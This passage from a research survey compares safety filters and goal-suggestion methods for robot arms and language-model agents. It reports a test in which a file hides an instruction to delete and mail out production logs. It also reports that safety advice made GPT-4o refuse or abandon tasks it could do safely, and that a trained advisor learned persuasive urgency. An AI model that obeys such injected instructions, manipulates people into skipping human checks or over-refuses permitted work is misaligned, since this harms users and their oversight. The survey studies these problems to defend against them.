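Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a web tool that explains conflicts between goals. The user chooses goals, sees a plan, asks why it doesn't satisfy some other wish, and then changes the goals. In their example, two trucks deliver parcels with limited fuel. When the user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café, the tool shows that if the truck did, either one of the parcels would not arrive or two parcels would have to travel in different trucks.

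Eifler and Hoffmann tested the tool with and without explanations on six planning researchers from their own group. The participants had no real interest in the parcels, so each wish was worth a number of points, and the aim was to find a plan with a high total. Eifler and Hoffmann describe the outcome as encouraging but preliminary. All six participants were specialists who already knew the method, so the test can't show how well it would work for anyone else. The points also made comparing plans easier than in real life, where people often have to discover what they prefer.

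People outside the field may not know what to ask. In a pilot study described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), lay users often struggled to formulate questions. They asked only a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended.

The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests questions. Other language models translate the user's words into a formal question and the planner's formal answer into ordinary language, while the planner does the reasoning. For example, a parent who plans to take the children to a match might ask how to find time to cook dinner and be told that they would have to cancel the match. SALT's users would probably need similar help, because if a robot only offers the brown bowl, they have to think of asking whether the red one would work from another position.

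*RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that combines explanations with new suggestions. When a person asks for several actions that can't all be part of one plan, the program finds the combinations that can. The person picks one, and the planner builds a plan around it. A conflict may make no sense to someone who misunderstands the situation, so they may need a further explanation before they can choose.

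In these systems, people discuss plans on a screen. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 18 people instead talked to a real robot while sharing three household tasks with it. The robot, MICoBot, proposes who should do each step, and the person can accept, refuse or make a counter-proposal. If the person assigns the robot a step it can't do, it explains this and proposes a different division of the work.

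MICoBot also accounts for refusals. It estimates the probability $p_H$ that the person will agree to help, and multiplies the time a step would take them by $\alpha / p_H$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of a minute of human effort relative to a minute of robot effort. Suppose a step takes the person 20 seconds and the robot 60, and $\alpha$ is 2. If the person is sure to agree, their weighted time is 40 seconds, so the robot asks. If they agree only half the time, their weighted time rises to 80 seconds, so the robot does the step itself.

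MICoBot's success rate was 50% higher than that of a system that relied on a language model alone, and more than 75% of participants preferred MICoBot. This is good evidence that people can negotiate with a robot during a task. But MICoBot changes only who does the work, whereas a person who accepts SALT's suggestion gets a different object, so people who would readily agree to close a box themselves might still refuse the wrong mug.

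### Accepting too readily

Over-reliance means accepting an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. If the affirmation bias found by Siu and colleagues carries over to suggested goals, people will accept some that they would have rejected after a little thought. An acceptance rate can't reveal this. Suppose that 20 of every 100 suggestions don't suit the person:

| Unsuitable suggestions that the person rejects | Suggestions accepted | Unsuitable among those accepted |
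|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0% |
| Half | 90% | 11% |
| One in ten | 98% | 18% |
| None | 100% | 20% |

People accept suggested goals more often when they check them less carefully. A robot that learned from acceptances would treat this careless approval as evidence that its suggestions were good.

SALT's acceptability study could not measure over-reliance, but its answers could serve as a baseline for measuring it. Participants answered before any robot had proposed anything, so a proposal could not have influenced them. Researchers could later have a robot make suggestions to the same people and compare their responses. If 35% had ruled out both bowls in advance but only 10% rejected a bowl when the robot offered it, the proposal would have changed some people's answers.

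The change could also be a reasonable compromise, since a bowl may be better than nothing once the mug is out of reach. Asking people again after they had used the bowl would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the person would need to know

A SALT suggestion contains only a goal. To make an informed check, the person would need more information, much of which the program already has or could get from a simulation.

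| What the person needs to know | Example | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Why the request failed | "The gripper would close without the red bowl." | A simulated run of the rejected goal |
| Whether another position would help | "The red bowl would work from further left." | The value network, applied to other starting states |
| Which purpose the program assumed | "This assumes that you want soup." | The input to the similarity measure |
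| What else would change | "The mug would probably fall over." | The end state of a simulated run |
| What the other options are | "The red mug would also work." | The other goals that passed |
| How often such suggestions fail | "About one in 20 fails." | A test of the whole search |

Reading all this for every bowl would be tedious, and Tulli and colleagues' participants preferred a robot that asked only one question. The program could mention only the fact most likely to surprise the person, but it would need a model of what they expect. For example, it would warn about the hose only if the model predicted that they had a pail in mind.

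A short animation of the predicted run would avoid this problem, because people could spot the surprise themselves. Eifler and Hoffmann's tool already animates plans for lay users. Animation suits SALT particularly well because SALT assumes that chance plays no part, so each goal has exactly one predicted run from a given starting state. A set of rules allows many runs, and an animation of one may leave out a bad outcome that occurs in another. With SALT, the animation would show the whole prediction, including a mug that falls over, provided that the simulator models the other objects.

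To test whether this works, researchers could include some deliberately faulty suggestions, such as a bowl that is wrong for the purpose or a run that knocks over the mug. They could then compare how many of the faulty suggestions people reject with and without the animation.

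## Extending the approach to language-model agents and learned world models

SALT's check for the robot arm relies on nineteen exact numbers about the scene, a hand-written formula for failure, a physics simulator and a list of three objects. A robot in a real kitchen has camera images instead of exact numbers, and a language-model agent, which acts through clicks, commands or other tool calls, may have only text. Jeong and colleagues name image-based policies and image representations of goals as future work. To work in such settings, a goal filter needs a description of the current situation, ways to measure failure and predict outcomes, and a set of goals that a program can search.

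### Describing the situation

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict what a robot will observe next. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and the rest of the network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute a safety filter from such latents in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. In one of their experiments, a real robot arm lifts an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. Recording the position of every sweet would be impractical, but a camera image shows whether any have spilled.

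A software agent's situation includes facts that a camera can't capture, such as whether it has permission to change a file. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose. Given these facts and the next tool call, the rest of the agent's transcript must not improve predictions of what happens. A statistical test on recorded runs can show that the chosen facts don't meet this requirement. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about whether the agent had obtained confirmation, four of the seven testable combinations of situation and tool call failed the test. However, passing the test doesn't prove that the chosen facts are sufficient.

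Leaving too much out of the state description can make safe control impossible. Suppose an agent proposes to repeat a rent payment. The filter should allow the second payment if the first failed, but block it if the first went through and only the receipt is missing. If the description doesn't record which happened, and both unpaid rent and a double payment count as failures, no response is right in both cases. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove that merging histories in this way can leave a filter with no situation it can certify as safe. This can happen even if the filter has accounted for every action the language model might propose.

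### How often learned filters block reachable goals

Similar losses occur when an encoder drops something that matters for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the effect in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball towards a goal and a block is placed at random. The camera images show the block, but the world model was trained without safety labels, and its latents did not record the block's position.

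To measure this effect, Mootz and colleagues group recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken at similar latents. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If six safe actions share a cell with one unsafe action, and four others are in a cell without any, the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can then block the unsafe action only by also blocking the six safe ones.

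The filters they ran with the planner were less crude because each used a trained classifier that can make different decisions within a cell. Conformal prediction set the classifier's threshold so that the filter would accept an unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

| Input to the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in a collision with a wall |
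|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% |
| Exact state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% |
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% |
| Latent of a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% |

Both filters that relied on a world model's latent roughly halved the share of reachable goals that the planner reached. The filter with a separate encoder avoided this loss but allowed more collisions with walls. In the planner runs, it used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. The share of safe actions refused is a poor guide to the number of goals lost. The filter with the exact state refused almost as many recorded actions as the one with the world model's latent, yet it let the planner reach nearly twice as many goals.

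The 2% limit also holds only on average. The filter on the world model's latent accepted about 2% of all unsafe actions but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block.

Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and their filters checked actions. But a goal filter that used the same latents would lack the same information, so it would give the same result for a goal behind the block as for one with a clear path. It would either reject a goal the ball could reach or approve one it could not.

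### Measuring failure

Some failures are easy to express as a number, such as the distance to an obstacle or the amount by which a purchase exceeds a budget. Spills are harder to quantify, so Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. This requires examples of each kind of failure in advance, but a person may mention a new kind at any time.

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, might be able to judge failures that nobody has labelled. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, showed eleven such models 500 simulated scenes and named one or more objects that the robot had to leave undisturbed. The robot had disturbed a named object in half of the scenes. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and 95% of the scenes without a failure. GPT-5.5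 recognised 53% and 91%. Five of the eleven models almost always answered that nothing had gone wrong.

These models only had to recognise a failure that had already happened, which should be easier than predicting one. Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to define failure for a safety filter, and trained their own filters on distances provided by a simulator.

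### Predicting outcomes without a simulator

A world model can replace a simulator. In their car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues train the value function on imagined runs of 25 steps, each starting from a real recorded image to keep the predictions from drifting too far from experience. They report that adding the filter to an imitation-learned policy reduced safety failures by 63.6%. Even a perfectly trained value function would provide assurance only for outcomes the world model can predict, and a model trained on data with no examples of a bag tearing may not predict that a bag will tear.

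For software agents, Baheri and Wei use logs. The logs show how often each tool call led to each result, and the program adds a margin for error that shrinks as the number of records grows. It then computes the highest probability of harm that any controller could cause behind the filter:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $k$ is the number of remaining steps, $D(s)$ contains the tool calls that the filter permits, and $V$ is 1 once harm has occurred. Since the true probabilities $P$ are unknown, the program uses the worst ones compatible with the logs. If the logs contain no example of a call in some situation, the program assumes the worst of the call's possible results, which engineers have to list beforehand. The logs therefore don't need to contain any accidents.

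Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, where the agent had to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected folder. They ran seven controllers 150 times each, using a scripted agent and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, the share of runs that caused harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% across controllers. With the filter, none of the 1,050 runs caused harm.

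The filter also raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on the task from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a blocked call the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, run without randomness, always opened with a forbidden call and never completed the task. The filter kept it safe, but only a goal filter would have warned the user beforehand that it would fail.

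### Replacing a language model's unsafe actions

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, bring reachability analysis to language models more directly. Their paper, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describes a filter called ReGuard. It computes a safety value over a language model's internal representation $z$ of a text description:

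$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

The margin $\ell$ is negative in the failure set, so higher is better, the reverse of SALT's convention. The minimum over a run is the margin at its worst moment, and the maximum over policies is the highest such margin that any policy can achieve. If $V(z)$ is below zero, no policy can avoid failure. Unlike the reach-avoid value, this value doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes its task.

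Pandya and colleagues train a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate this value for each possible action. If the main language model proposes an action with a value of zero or below, ReGuard generates a replacement. It chooses each word by combining the learned safety value with the probability the original Llama model assigns to that word, which keeps the text fluent.

In the driving test, the program receives a written description of a simulated car's position and the surrounding obstacles, and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. ReGuard's replacement policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove the whole way. A version with access to the exact state did so in 85.2% of runs, so working from text lowered the safe success rate by about eight percentage points. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached the goal safely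 in 39.5%.

ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving, approving 44% of the actions from which ReGuard's replacement policy then failed to recover. SALT's filter for the arm approved a similar share of failing cases near its boundary, but the two samples are not comparable.

Pandya and colleagues also let three other language models drive, with ReGuard taking over only when it predicted a failure. ReGuard produced the highest success rate for all three without retraining. A monitor that could only stop the car had fewer failures, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and it didn't increase the number of successful drives. Adding a replacement policy to this monitor hardly helped, because the monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision and often intervened too late.

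In the shopping test, an agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget by removing no more than five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), while the untrained version of ReGuard's small model succeeded from five (62.5%). With so few carts, ReGuard's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to almost 100%.

The shopping test also shows that an action filter can allow actions that don't meet the person's needs. The margin is the budget minus the cart total, so every cart under $50 counts as safe, even one without the item the person needed most. A goal filter could have offered a choice between several affordable carts.

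In the third test, ReGuard wrote advice for a driver played by another language model. ReGuard received the correct steering action and only had to put it into words. When it gave advice only at moments of predicted danger, the share of successful drives rose from 45% to 64%. For a simulated driver that responded only to urgent advice, ReGuard used capital letters and stressed the danger, and the share rose from 26% to 42%.

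No people took part, and the training rewarded whatever wording led to a safe drive. Emphatic wording may be justified just before a collision. But if engineers trained a goal filter to get its suggestions accepted, it could learn to persuade people to skip the human check that SALT relies on.

ReGuard filters actions rather than goals. Its safety specification is fixed, and Pandya and colleagues leave requirements that vary between users for future work.

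### Constraints stated in language

Other filters do accept new safety requirements while the robot is working. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a navigation system for instructions such as "be quiet around the patient's bed". A language model translates each instruction into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the speed limits. If an instruction is ambiguous, it prompts the user to clarify. A vision system locates the object, and a predictive filter simulates possible motions and changes the robot's movement when necessary. An engineer can read the completed form to see how the system interpreted the instruction.

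Tabbara and colleagues instead feed the text of the constraint directly into a learned value function. In one test, a simulated arm had to move a block while avoiding whichever objects the constraint named. The original controller, which did not use the constraint, hit a named object in 76% of scenes but always finished the task. With the filter working from camera images, collisions fell to 46%, but task completion also fell, to 40%.

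The filter distinguished between objects. When the controller steered towards an object, the arm touched it 26% of the time if the constraint named it, and 74% of the time if it didn't. For objects that had not appeared in training, the rates were much closer, at 52% and 60%.

Mathematically, a constraint $c$ resembles a goal $g$, since either can be an extra state that stays constant throughout a predicted run. In $V(s; c)$, the constraint determines the failure set, and if an action fails the check, the filter changes the action and keeps the constraint. In SALT's $V^\pi(s; g)$, the goal determines the target set and the policy's actions, and if the check fails, the filter changes the goal.

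Searching over constraints would be dangerous. If a robot couldn't avoid both the milk box and the wine bottle, the closest constraint it could satisfy might be to avoid only the milk box. A combined value, $V^\pi(s; g, c)$, could let the robot search over goals while keeping the constraint fixed. The robot might then suggest a bowl it can reach without going near the wine.

The wording of a sentence doesn't always reveal whether it expresses a goal or a constraint. In another of Tabbara and colleagues' tests, the "constraint" was to grasp a block of a certain colour, and failure meant being too far from that block, so the constraint was a goal in another form. When the instruction asked for a cube but the object of that colour was a cylinder, the arm still grasped the correct sequence of objects in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether to refuse or use the closest match depends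 on what the user wants. SALT would ask before making such a substitution.

### Searching for another request

In SALT, the arm has three possible goals and the car's goals lie on a line. A request to a language-model agent can be any sentence, so a program can't list every possible goal or sample points near one. A language model could write a few alternative goals for the filter to check, but the situation description would have to contain the facts that determine whether each goal is met. Baheri and Wei's facts include whether a write to a folder was confirmed, but not whether an email reached the right person, so checking that goal would need new facts and new logs.

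The existing filters also compute the wrong value for this purpose. ReGuard estimates whether the best possible controller could avoid failure, and Baheri and Wei compute how much harm the worst permitted controller could do. Neither value depends on which language model is in use. But a goal filter has to predict whether a particular model will finish the task, so engineers would have to recompute or at least retest the filter whenever they replaced the model.

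That prediction would have to be a probability, because language models and their surroundings don't always respond the same way. With Baheri and Wei's filter in place, the 7-billion-parameter model completed its task in 55% to 59% of runs. Someone has to decide whether that rate is high enough to approve the goal.

Taheri and colleagues' program removes dangerous sub-tasks from an instruction before a language-model planner carries it out, but it uses a language model to judge each sub-task instead of computing a value from predicted outcomes.

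### Changing the means, changing the goal or refusing

A filter should establish why the original goal failed before looking for a different one. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between goals that a robot can achieve safely if it takes precautions and goals that are harmful in themselves. It includes ten conditionally safe task configurations, such as watering a plant next to a power strip, and five inherently unsafe ones, such as cutting a battery with a knife. Another eight contain no hazard.

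Combining this distinction with the reach-avoid value gives four cases:

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's policy reaches the goal safely | No power strip is near the plant | Go ahead |
| Only a different plan reaches it safely | The robot can move the power strip first | Change the means |
| No plan reaches it safely from here, but a similar goal passes | The robot can't move the strip, but another plant also needs water | Suggest the other goal |
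| Achieving the goal is itself a failure | Cutting a battery | Refuse |

SALT can't distinguish the last three cases, because its value is above zero in all of them. If the robot's policy always pours water without moving the strip, SALT would reject the plant and might suggest another, even though moving the strip would be enough. Jeong and colleagues mention "task-level alternatives" as future work, which might include such changes of plan. The benchmark doesn't include harmless goals that are out of reach, which is the case that suits SALT best.

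A model can recognise a hazard without changing its plan suitably. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, all from before 2025. In one task, a person's hand was close to the fruit a robot had to cut. GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also identified it every time, asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80.

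Safety warnings can make a model overcautious. On four conditionally safe tasks, Zhang and colleagues added safety advice to the instruction, such as moving flour away before lighting a candle. More runs ended safely for all three models tested, but GPT-4o's rate of safe completion fell by 38 percentage points. The share of its runs that ended safely without achieving the goal rose from 7% to 52%. The benchmark does not count a refusal as safe completion when the model could have done the task safely.

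For an inherently unsafe goal, refusal is the correct response. The benchmark counts a refusal only if the model explicitly decides not to pursue the goal, so a crash or an unreadable answer doesn't qualify. The reach-avoid value can express this case exactly. If every state in the target set is also in the failure set, the robot can't reach the target without failing, so the value is above zero from every starting state and under every policy. But this works only if the designers have included the harm in the failure set. In SALT, the arm fails only when it closes its gripper on nothing, so the filter wouldn't stop it from picking up a knife.

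Searching for the closest alternative is also the wrong response to a harmful request. The goal most similar to damaging a laptop with a knife may be damaging a phone, which would pass the safety filter if the designers had protected only laptops. The program should check whether the request is harmful in itself before it searches for an alternative.
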